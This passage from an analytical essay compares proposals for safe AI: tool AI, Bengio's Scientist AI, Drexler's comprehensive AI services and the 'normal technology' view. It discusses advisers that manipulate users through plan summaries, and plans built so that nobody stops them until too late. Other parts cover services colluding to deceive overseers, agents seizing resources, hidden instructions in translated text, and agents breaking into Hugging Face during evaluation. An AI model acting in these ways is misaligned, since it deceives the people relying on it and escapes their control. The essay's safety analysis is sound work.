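Tallinn's main objection in the emails was that the separation is easy to undo. Even if a tool only predicts, somebody can write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for which packets of data to send over the internet to reach some goal, and then sends them. Tallinn's example was the goal of minimizing the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program makes the predictor part of a powerful agent without changing the predictor itself.

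Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, though he was less sure how much the resulting system could achieve by sending data alone. He replied that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the two, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He expected developers to let software act only once they were very confident it was safe. Tallinn thought this required too many things to go right together, since a tool had to arrive first, have no side effects, and never serve as a component of something else. He gave this scenario a chance of less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent.

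A system administrator commenting under Karnofsky's post described the same drift in ordinary work. He would write a program to answer a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. He learned to do this without causing damage only through long experience, and the results still sometimes surprised him.

In hindsight, Tallinn has the stronger argument on this point. Developers build many of today's AI agents by placing a language model inside a loop, in which other software carries out the model's output and returns the result as new input. The model is still separable from the loop, since anyone can remove it. But the loop is just as easy to add back, and designing a tool safely does not determine what its users will attach to it.

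### What a good planner contains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with the Singularity Institute, answered on 12 June 2012 in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He accepted that a planner that only advises might be the right thing to build, but denied that it would be simple or would make his field unnecessary.

He first criticized the line of code that goes through all possible actions. No real planner can do that, because a plan with thirty steps and ten options at each step has 10³⁰ versions. Route-finding software relies on shortcuts such as the A* method, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore the most promising roads first. Faster variants guarantee only a route whose length is within a known factor of the shortest. For harder problems there may be no such guarantee, and the answer depends on which plans the search method happens to generate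 easily. The score a person specifies therefore only partly determines what the system will recommend.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue that a strong planner might have to do original research and write its own code, all inside the step that Karnofsky labelled "calculate". Checking a proposed solution is trivial, but computer scientists took about fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and about fifteen more to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. No human brain could find those solutions by its own planning alone. People had to study the structure of the problem and write new software, and a planner meant to surpass humanity at such tasks would have to do the same.

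This weakens the basis of the separability argument. Looking up a distance has no side effects, but research can involve running experiments, writing programs and using more computing power, all of which are actions. Tallinn had made the same complaint about Karnofsky's prediction function, calling it "a rug" under which every problem could be swept. Karnofsky replied that a computer comparing several actions must be able to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do when they think. He is right about comparing actions, and his reply partly answers the harder case of research, because programmers can fix the hardware and data in advance and require the system to request anything more. However, these limits make the system a weaker planner.

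Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently powerful search may find a solution that nobody intended, and that a search clever enough to manage its own progress may plan how to get the means to search better. A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter, said that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. Another view in the discussion was that tools remain safer because people can see what the tools are doing, and that nobody expects an agent to emerge inside a modern constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. That reply is convincing for constraint solvers, which apply a fixed procedure to a problem that people have fully specified, but less convincing for a system that invents its own procedures.

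### What the summary leaves out

Karnofsky's second step is also harder than it looks. If Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky's other example was a planner that proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, when nobody can verify by inspection how the protein will fold. A usable answer has to leave out almost everything, so something must decide what to keep.

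Scoring explanations as well as plans, the obvious fix, makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and close. The patient commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. A system rewarded for the accuracy of what the user comes to believe can score well with a self-fulfilling prophecy like this one, while a system rewarded only for the outcome can score well with a useful falsehood.

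Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, thought that the ability to summarize was nearly the whole problem. He imagined asking a very capable tool to prevent human suffering. Its plans would probably be less clear than "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". A plan would more likely be to fund a certain laboratory, write to a certain politician or type a long series of commands, and people could judge it only by its summary. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, then a plan to rewire their minds so that they agree would rank at the top. People also cannot pick the best summaries by inspection, since they don't know what is being summarized. Armstrong allowed for practice on toy problems and for spot checks, but thought they offered little security.

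He also argued that the usual safeguard, stopping a plan when it begins to go wrong, would affect which plans the system proposes. A plan to kill people one after another would fail as soon as somebody noticed the first deaths, so a system that took this into account would score it low. It would give higher scores to plans that nobody could stop, or would want to stop, until it was too late. For similar reasons it would favour plans that led people to return to it for advice or release it from its restrictions.

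The best answer to Armstrong is a system that rates each plan by what would happen if people carried it out, then reports the ratings by a fixed procedure. The ratings ignore the report's effect on its readers, so the system has no incentive to mislead them. Several commenters on Armstrong's essay defended Karnofsky this way. Armstrong's argument that an adviser would manipulate its readers therefore applies only when the score includes their reaction. Today's chatbots meet that condition, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Even without that training, a truthful report may omit what the user would have minded most.

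Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued to debate whether people could read a tool's answers in the comments below Yudkowsky's reply. They discussed AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which predicts its future inputs by weighing a vast set of possible programs. Yudkowsky said its designers would have no idea how those programs represented the world, because they would see only a forecast of the next signal. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not work the way his mind does either, yet its makers had built a display he could use. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and its individual predictions were very hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of examining the reasons for its predictions, but neither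 man checked. They mainly disagreed about how far experience with ordinary software applies to much more complex systems.

### When people stop checking

Requiring a person to approve each action prevents mistakes only if that person sometimes refuses. Yudkowsky imagined users who, after a dozen answers they would have to take on faith, demand plans they can understand. Users might also stop asking for explanations and follow the advice. Ordinary habit is enough to cause this, even without Armstrong's seductive plans. Stiegler thought people lose knowledge to their machines in the same way. Doctors at a hospital with a tool AI might sign every prescription themselves and yet no longer be able to tell a good diagnosis from a bad one.

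Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software advises. He argued that people mainly notice the programs that talk to them. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and factory robots move without a person approving each action. Consulting a person would usually cost too much or add too little. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later developed this into a general argument that agents outcompete tools.

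Karnofsky had allowed for some of this by proposing that developers could drop particular steps of human review, one domain at a time, once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. Ordinary automation works this way, and the approach is sensible where mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. But a good record on easy cases may be a poor guide to rare and serious ones.

Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example suggests a better defence of checking than either man gave. It took decades to find a program that solves any position in 20 moves, but anyone can confirm a particular solution by turning the faces. A chemist who cannot predict how a protein folds can still make the protein and test it. A person can supervise a system far more capable than they are when testing an answer is much easier than finding it and a failed test does little harm. Advice on how to run an economy or win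 a war meets neither condition. Tool AI is therefore safest in science and engineering, and the argument for it weakens as questions become political or their consequences irreversible.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky came to rely on the distinction less. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he explained part of its original appeal. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed the Singularity Institute's arguments, so he inferred that experts must have a strong objection they had not bothered to publish. His best guess at that objection was the difference between tools and agents.

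The response to Bostrom's book undid that inference. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss the book, but it drew wide and favourable attention, and at least one leading researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that aligning a machine's values with people's was a problem. The critics of the book whom Karnofsky read did not use the tool argument. He concluded that most of the experts had never considered the matter, so their silence is poor evidence either for or against the distinction.

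Karnofsky's more important reason was technical. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward signal and adjusts itself to get more reward. He thought this might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains networks with very many adjustable numbers, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its conclusions. He had recognized both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still did not rule tools out, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

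The separability argument assumed that programmers could withhold a system's power to act, and that the calculation behind its output would be a list of options with scores people could understand. With deep learning, programmers can still send any system's output to a screen instead of a motor or a bank account, but they can no longer assume that the calculation takes this form. A person looking at the screen then sees a recommendation without the reasons that were supposed to let them judge it safely.

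### Scientist AI and the campaign for tools

In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, and colleagues returned to the idea with a different design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. It has a world model that generates theories that could explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty, so when several theories fit the evidence, the answer should reflect all of them.

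The proposal responds to the weakness that Karnofsky noticed in 2016. He had expected programmers to take a system that chooses actions and replace its last instruction. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid training the system to choose actions, by rewarding good explanations instead of success or approval. This would also remove readers' reactions, on which Armstrong's argument depends, from the score. Yudkowsky's question about the inside of the planner remains, because finding good theories of a complicated world is itself a demanding search. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can match agents trained in the usual way.

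The same paper also proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. When another system proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would cause harm, and a fixed rule blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The Scientist AI still has no goal, but it is now part of a system that acts, and the safety of that system depends on how accurate the harm estimates are. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organization in Montreal, in June 2025 to build systems of this kind. Tallinn, who had told Karnofsky fourteen years earlier that one careless connection could make a safe predictor disastrous, was among its early funders.

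Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants developers to build powerful systems that lack at least one of these, such as a superhuman model of protein structure, which is neither general nor autonomous, or a knowledgeable general assistant that takes no action by itself. Karnofsky relied on programmers' good sense and Bengio relies on how the system learns, while Aguirre proposes laws. These would cap the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and impose stricter liability on developers whose systems combine all three properties. A cap on computing power limits how capable a system can become, but it does not stop a customer from putting a permitted assistant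 inside a loop like Tallinn's, so his scheme has to rely on liability for that case.

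## Comprehensive AI services: general intelligence without a general agent

Karnofsky proposed keeping AI from acting, but Drexler's model includes many systems that act. A program that steers a car counts as an AI service because it delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler relied on these limits for safety, whereas Karnofsky had relied on a person reading the AI's output on a screen.

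Even with these limits, Drexler thought that AI services could eventually exceed human ability at every task, and that AI could speed up its own development with no obvious ceiling. He denied only that this requires a single machine that can do everything and pursues its own goals.

### Research that speeds up research

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers mostly pictured one agent rewriting its own code. Drexler kept the idea of feedback but did not assume such an agent. He argued that if advances in AI gradually automate or speed up all human tasks, they will do the same for the parts of AI research that people still do, and each improvement will help to produce the next.

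This argument does not require one system to carry out the whole process. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips, and a worker can do any one of them without being able to do all the others. By 2017 researchers had automated parts of several of these jobs. Some programs searched for better network designs, and others for better rules for adjusting a network during training. People still decided what these programs would search through, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time.

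Drexler also argued that a machine that improves itself until it can seize power must first become good at building AI. Its developers could apply that skill to ordinary research while the machine was still harmless. Putting the whole process inside one autonomous agent would be harder, and he saw no benefit in it.

Partial automation has a limit, however. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most ten times faster. Developers in a hurry would therefore want to remove the remaining people, and critics feared that this would sacrifice safety. In response, Drexler distinguished between participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means working inside the research loop, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching what the process uses and produces so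 that people can intervene if necessary. Both can happen alongside the loop without delaying it. Drexler thought basic research could run with little human participation because better algorithms and tools do not affect the outside world until someone builds an application with them. Applications need closer human involvement, but that involvement helps make the product useful.

The claim about basic research is weaker than the rest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were under evaluation, which is part of development. Research done by agents with access to computers can therefore affect the world before anyone releases a product. Monitoring could still catch this, but it has to work during the research as well as after it.

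### A service for making services

Drexler thought that discussions of superintelligence had confused learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for knowing how to do things. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and software developers routinely separate learning from competence. A company can train a system, stop the training and release a version that never changes. Developers of self-driving cars pool the experience of the whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car, so the cars do not each learn to drive.

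Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In a world of services, this ability is itself a service, or a group of them. Suppose someone wants a system to design a kind of aircraft part that no existing service handles. One service asks the client about anything unclear in the request, and another writes a technical specification. Others propose designs for the new system, train it, test it for faults and, after release, collect complaints and prepare an upgrade. The finished system cannot build other AI systems, and the services that built it do not design parts.

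Drexler called the services comprehensive because, if no existing service can do a task, some combination of development services can produce one that does. He wrote that the C in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the G in AGI. The development services also need developers, but he called this regress "loopy, not infinite", because development services can improve one another, just as toolmakers use tools.

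Drexler wanted these services to include a model that predicts what people would approve or disapprove of. Developers could train it on news, fiction, court records and advice columns, since much of what people write concerns what others did and whether they should have done it. Other services could then check their plans against its predictions. This check can rule out plans whose intended results people would hate, but it offers less protection against side effects nobody foresaw, because the model evaluates only the outcomes that another system has predicted.

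### The example of translation

Language translation was Drexler's main example of a service that could be superintelligent and safe. A translator takes in a text and produces a translation, and then the task is over. To translate very well, it would need to know about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, because texts mention all of them. Drexler used the example to separate what a system knows from what it tries to do, since a translator could know more about the world than any person and still only translate.

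He drew on Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017. Google had trained one system on 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the same number as in a system for a single pair, and its quality came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair systems. Researchers found that its internal codes for sentences with the same meaning in different languages lay close together, and far from the codes for sentences with other meanings. The system therefore seemed to represent meaning partly independently of language, although it could only translate.

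The example also bears on the worry about how to tell a machine what we want. Google's developers defined translation well enough through training data, a measure of success and limits on computing power, without writing a formal definition. Drexler added that optimization makes such a system more focused, and that the parts of a well-optimized development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". If developers select for quality and efficiency together, any effort the system spends on something else counts against it.

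That argument is convincing where the score penalizes wasted effort and unused skills take many resources to keep. It is weaker where a skill takes almost no extra resources because the system already needs it for something else. A translator that understands computer manuals in twenty languages has much of what it needs to write programs, and developers selecting for efficiency have little reason to remove that. Drexler said it was an open question how many tasks resemble translation. He also warned that the same broad understanding would be enormously risky in an autonomous corporation that maximized profit without constraints.

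### Why rational parts need not make a rational whole

Drexler devoted a chapter to arguing that a collection of services need not behave like one very capable agent, even if every service is highly capable and consistent in its choices. He began with the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s and which Omohundro also used. An agent satisfies the theorem's conditions if it can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, no outcome is so good or bad that chances cease to matter, and mixing the same third outcome into two gambles does not reverse its preference between them. The theorem shows that such an agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

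The conditions are very easy to meet. An agent breaks them only by making choices that no utility function could produce. A system that never acts, acts only once, or is indifferent between all outcomes therefore meets them. So does a translator that always gives the same output for the same input, because a utility function can assign 1 to that output and 0 to every other. The theorem therefore does not show that a rational system has goals about the wider world. If intelligence can serve nearly any goal, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, high intelligence does not supply such goals either.

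The theorem also applies to one agent at a time, and there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several. Game theory shows that rational agents can end up with a result that all of them like less than another they could have had. A voting example, which is not Drexler's own, shows how a group can lack a utility function altogether. Three planning services rank a tram, a railway and a bus network:

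| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | Tram | Railway | Bus |
| Service B | Railway | Bus | Tram |
| Service C | Bus | Tram | Railway |

Each service has consistent preferences, but by majority vote the group prefers the tram to the railway, the railway to the bus and the bus to the tram. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because the tram would need a higher utility than itself.

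In the last step of his argument, Drexler points out that a client can ask one service a question and then ask a competing service to find fault with the answer. Anyone who treats the services as a single agent assumes that clients can't do this.

The argument shows that a set of rational services need not amount to one agent, but it doesn't settle whether they might become one. Omohundro would point out that the three services could go round in circles like his traveller, using up resources with each change of plan, and that their owner would then have a reason to impose a single ranking. A coordinator with one scoring rule and authority over the others would make the group behave much more like an agent. Drexler accepted part of this, noting that evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors, so the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern".

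### Bounded goals

The chess robots in Omohundro's papers caused trouble even though chess is a narrow subject. Drexler recalled Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and Drexler's own doctoral adviser, likewise observing in about 1990 that a machine could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Because a narrow subject does not make a goal bounded, Drexler wanted limits on the scope, duration and resources of the task itself.

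Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence lists five intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. Drexler pointed out that these help only if the final goal concerns the future and is open-ended. For example, a system that has to translate one sentence gains nothing by ensuring it exists next year.

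The chess program described earlier gained 0.125 in expected utility by taking over other computers. If its score also subtracted more than 0.125 for the extra computing power, it would leave those computers alone, however intelligent it was. The penalty must be large enough, though, and must count computers that nobody authorized the program to use. Setting such limits is ordinary engineering for a translation system, but for a system that runs a company or a research programme, much of the problem is deciding what to penalize.

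Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a further difficulty in a comment on a summary of Drexler's report by Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley. Suppose a planning service is asked to produce a plan to cure cancer. The service is bounded because it stops when the plan is finished, but the plan may still include deceiving people and gathering resources, or even cause human extinction. Shah replied that the dangerous intermediate goals had moved from the service into the plan, where he thought people could find and correct them more easily, though he admitted that he could not really say why. Dai's objection was in effect Armstrong's problem of judging a plan by its summary. Drexler, like Karnofsky's defenders, advised scoring each plan as if the client had already accepted it, but somebody must still notice what is wrong with the plan.

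Drexler conceded that the five intermediate goals would reappear in the system as a whole. Developers discard useless software, so surviving software tends to be the kind that avoids being discarded. Security services protect programs from tampering, competition drives technical improvement, and successful services attract money and hardware. He called these tendencies tropisms, a word from botany for the way a plant grows towards light. The world economy already shows all of them, and few people would say it has a will. But the comparison is only partly reassuring to anyone worried about control, because nobody can steer the economy.

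### Keeping services from colluding

Drexler wanted to use very capable AI systems to check one another, but this fails if the systems cooperate to deceive the people relying on them. In about 1990, Minsky encouraged him to write up a way of getting trustworthy answers from untrusted machines. Drexler did so more than 25 years later, listing the conditions that help or hinder collusion.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
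|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| The deception survives if some refuse to join | One refusal exposes it |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Repeated dealings in which everyone sees what the others do | Single decisions, mostly unseen |
| Everyone knows the circumstances, and knows that the others know | Participants lack much of this knowledge |

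He argued that good engineering leads to the conditions on the right anyway. Several systems propose answers because competition improves the answers. Several critics look for errors, and any one of them can expose a false answer. Each copy starts with no memory of earlier problems and receives only the information its task requires, so it has no past favours to return and little information about who else is involved.

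The value of many critics depends on how different they are. Suppose each critic has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a particular deception. If ten critics work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. If the ten are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the chance stays near 70 per cent, even if they don't collude. Drexler's method is therefore sound where developers can obtain diverse critics. That diversity may be expensive, because a few companies now train most of the leading models on much the same kinds of text.

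### The dangers Drexler listed

Drexler did not present services as safe in themselves. He expected highly capable services to make it easier to build the autonomous, self-modifying agents that other writers feared. They would also help people with bad intentions, threaten jobs, privacy and military security, and please people while harming them, as addictive games already do. Groups of services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. He wrote that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, and that systems deliberately built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, are particularly hard to deal with. He described a system with internet access and the task of maximizing the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid.

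He thought somebody would eventually build a dangerous general agent unless others prevented it. He hoped highly capable services would come first, so that people could use them to strengthen their defences and work out how to control the agent.

In the comments under Shah's summary, Dai doubted that there would be time to prepare. He asked why nobody would assemble an agent from the available services, or have the services design one, as soon as they could. Shah suggested that such an agent would be hardly more capable than the services it came from, and so could not take over. Dai answered that, if so, Drexler would not have needed to discuss special defences against it. He guessed that Drexler expected a delay because a general agent would require conceptual breakthroughs that services would not. Shah shared that intuition, since the methods of 2019 produced systems that planned only over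 limited periods, but he agreed that the arguments were not conclusive. Most of Drexler's optimism about general agents depends on this period of preparation, and therefore on a forecast that general agents would be harder to build than services.

### Would one general system do better?

Drexler held that dividing work among specialists is efficient, for machines as for people. Shah thought deep learning had shown the opposite, because systems trained end to end on a whole task had overtaken computer vision and language systems built from separately designed parts. He therefore expected services to arrive before a general agent, but expected the agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody built it. He also doubted that separating learning from use was enough, because a system with an external memory can go on learning and planning after its developers have stopped training it.

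Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler over several months, and Drexler commented on drafts of his account of it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. His main objection, as he put it in another posting of the essay, *Comments on CAIS*, is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A service that manages an entire drug research programme must plan over years, deal with surprises and persuade people, so it looks much like an agent. A thousand small services may each be harmless, but something has to coordinate them, and that coordinator raises the same difficulty.

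Ngo thought that the first strongly superhuman general system would most likely be an open-ended agent, partly because humans, the only general intelligence we know, are open-ended agents. Drexler had already answered this kind of argument by saying that evolution had to make organisms that keep themselves alive and learn from their own experience, while engineers can copy a trained system, run it for a minute and delete it. He also argued that even if machines need human-like experience to acquire general skills, acquiring those skills does not give them human life goals.

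Drexler replied to the efficiency objection that an agent able to do everything must contain the same variety of functions as a set of services, so combining them in one agent hides the complexity without removing it. He was right about what a general system must be able to do. But his argument is little help in judging whether an agent or a set of services is easier to build, and his expectation that services would be easier was the part of his case that later developments were most likely to disprove.

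### Foundation models

One month after the report appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text. Its successors became foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people adapt to many uses. One such model can now translate, summarize, write programs and answer medical questions. Drexler's report had envisioned separate systems for translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, each drawing on narrower services. Critics could fairly say that he missed the field's most important development just before it happened.

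In 2023, Drexler reviewed his 2019 report and agreed that language models had departed far from anything he had anticipated, but he still thought its abstract model fitted. He described a service as a role that a system fills, however the system works inside. A general model becomes a translator or a programming assistant through further training and instructions, and smaller specialized versions can be cheaper and more reliable. General ability, he argued, makes specialization easier. This is a fair reading of the 2019 report, in which he had insisted on separating what a system does from how it works and had allowed that a translator could have unlimited knowledge of the world.

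He conceded more on other points. Language models had shown that one system could have many abilities, and he acknowledged that this significantly weakened his argument from complexity, though he did not think it decisive. General agents looked more directly accessible than he had supposed, and he now considered their development likely, though he saw no good reason to develop them. He was not reassured by the possibility that a language model has no goals of its own, because it could still play the part of a system that pursues goals, including very bad ones, if somebody prompted it to.

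The objection weakens the safety argument more than the definition. In 2019, a service was expected to be limited partly by its construction, because training and selection would leave a translator good at little besides translating. A translation service built on a foundation model has the abilities of all the other services, so if someone hides an instruction in the text to be translated, the model may follow it. Its limits come from instructions, further training and access restrictions, and if these fail, it can do things that a narrowly trained translator could not.

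Drexler's later proposals put more weight on how the parts are arranged. He contrasted a unitary agent with an open agency, an organization in which different models fill different roles and people can see what passes between them. Some models propose plans, others criticize them, and people choose. Agents with limited tasks and budgets then carry out the pieces while other systems monitor the results, much as a government department separates drafting, review, approval and execution. The models may be general, or even copies of one another with different instructions, although the calculation about critics shows why copies make poor reviewers. The open agency is closer to current practice than the 2019 picture of a vast pool of specialists. It also makes clear that someone has to set up the roles and keep them separate, because general models will not do this on their own.

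### AI doing AI research

The report's central forecast was that AI research would be automated step by step, with people moving from technical work to describing tasks and judging results. By Drexler's 2023 review, developers were using language models to write training data for other language models and to judge their answers during training. No model rewrote itself, so he could present this as AI improving AI without a self-modifying agent. He also acknowledged that the fast, self-feeding basic research he had discussed in 2019 had not yet occurred.

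It is hard to measure how far such automation has gone. If a company used its own model to count the share of its research that the model led, the model's blind spots would affect the count, because deciding who led a piece of work takes judgement. Drexler's advice on critics applies here, since a rating by unrelated systems or outside researchers would be more credible. The share of work that AI leads also differs from the speed of progress. If the model led a fifth of the work and did it instantly, while the rest went at its old pace, research would be only a quarter faster.

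Foundation models cast doubt on Drexler's claim that self-transforming general-purpose agents have no natural role in AI research and would be among its products, not its components. A general-purpose language model that writes training data for other models is both a product and a component of that research, and specialized tools did not make it unnecessary. He can fairly reply that such a model does not transform itself, and that even an agent is a service by his definition if its assignment is limited. A research agent that gets a question, a budget and a deadline, and then stops, meets that definition, however general the model behind it.

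This reply defends the model but makes it harder to test. CAIS includes agents among its services, and Drexler held that anyone who says a general agent could do something comprehensive services cannot has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. On that reading, almost any useful AI system is compatible with CAIS, and hardly any evidence about automated research could refute it. A more interesting, testable version holds that the work will stay divided into tasks with real limits and that people will choose those tasks. Evidence against it would include agents that carry their own aims from one assignment to the next, agents that take computing power and access beyond what the assignment allows, and companies that let their models set their research priorities.

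## AI as normal technology: capable systems kept from holding power

Narayanan and Kapoor rely for safety mainly on limits outside the AI system, in what companies, regulators and users allow it to do, whereas Drexler relied on limits built into each task. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one and argue that it should be treated as one. They count even electricity as normal, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

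"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the economy slowly, because inventions take a long time to reach everyday use, and that people can keep even very capable AI systems from gaining dangerous power. In September 2025 its authors pointed out in their newsletter, which they had renamed after the essay, that a reader can accept one argument and doubt the other. Slow adoption by firms is therefore not, on its own, evidence that capable AI will stay under control.

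### From methods to applications to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress in AI into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language model, and companies turn them into applications, such as a program that drafts legal letters. People and organizations then adopt the applications, and the effects spread as firms rearrange their work and governments change the law. Each stage has its own speed, and a breakthrough in methods does not benefit a hospital until the later stages follow.

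AI methods can improve quickly. "AI as Normal Technology" describes them as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the programming that a new task requires. Machine learning let programmers collect examples instead of working out rules, and language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation program. Researchers can still slow themselves down by crowding around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. But the paper says its argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

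Applications take longer to develop where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive on harder roads and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Many organizations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to learn each sector's work separately.

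Laboratory results can mislead developers too. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing its predictions partly repeated what doctors had concluded.

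Adoption depends on how fast people and institutions change. "AI as Normal Technology" takes its main example from the economic historian Paul David, who studied the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

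### How fast AI is spreading

A study from August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In the September reply they distinguished deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

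US Census Bureau figures fit this account, with about 18 per cent of firms using AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, six points a year, half of all firms would be using AI in 2031. The pace could change, since technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The figures also do not distinguish a firm that uses AI once a week from one that has reorganized around it, and they may miss employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

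The best-known critics of the view are the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that appeared two weeks before the essay. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members contest six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control without alignment is enough, that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside, and that distant risks need no preparation now.

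The critics argue that Narayanan and Kapoor judge how fast AI spreads by its most cautious users, when the boldest users determine the speed. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign contracts and train its staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The critics cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys probably counted different things as use. Neither shows how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment, which matters most for this dispute.

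The critics are more persuasive about whose adoption of AI matters most, which they think is that of AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators. If that research speeds up enough, AI could become far more capable while most firms are still deciding whether to buy it, and nobody could see this coming from the Census figures. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover armed forces.

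The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years. Its members reject the idea that learning from the real world must take decades, since a teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours. The teenager already has years of practice at seeing and moving, but a system trained on broad data also brings general knowledge to a new task, so developers may need less data per task in future. Some delays would remain however well a system learned. For example, a drug trial cannot finish before patients have had time to respond.

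Narayanan and Kapoor replied that self-improvement matters much less to their view than to their critics', because an AI system that redesigns itself still needs other people's permission, data, money and equipment to affect the world. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their safety argument by replacing the word "intelligence", which they think has confused the debate, with "capability" and "power". Power is the ability to change one's environment. A language model that can write a perfect payment order but has no access to a bank account lacks the power to make the payment, while a junior clerk who can sign payments has that power regardless of the clerk's other abilities.

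Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared path to loss of control into two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably go on increasing indefinitely, so people have to prevent one of these steps. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead doubt that developers can guarantee good aims, and they expect people to succeed at withholding power.

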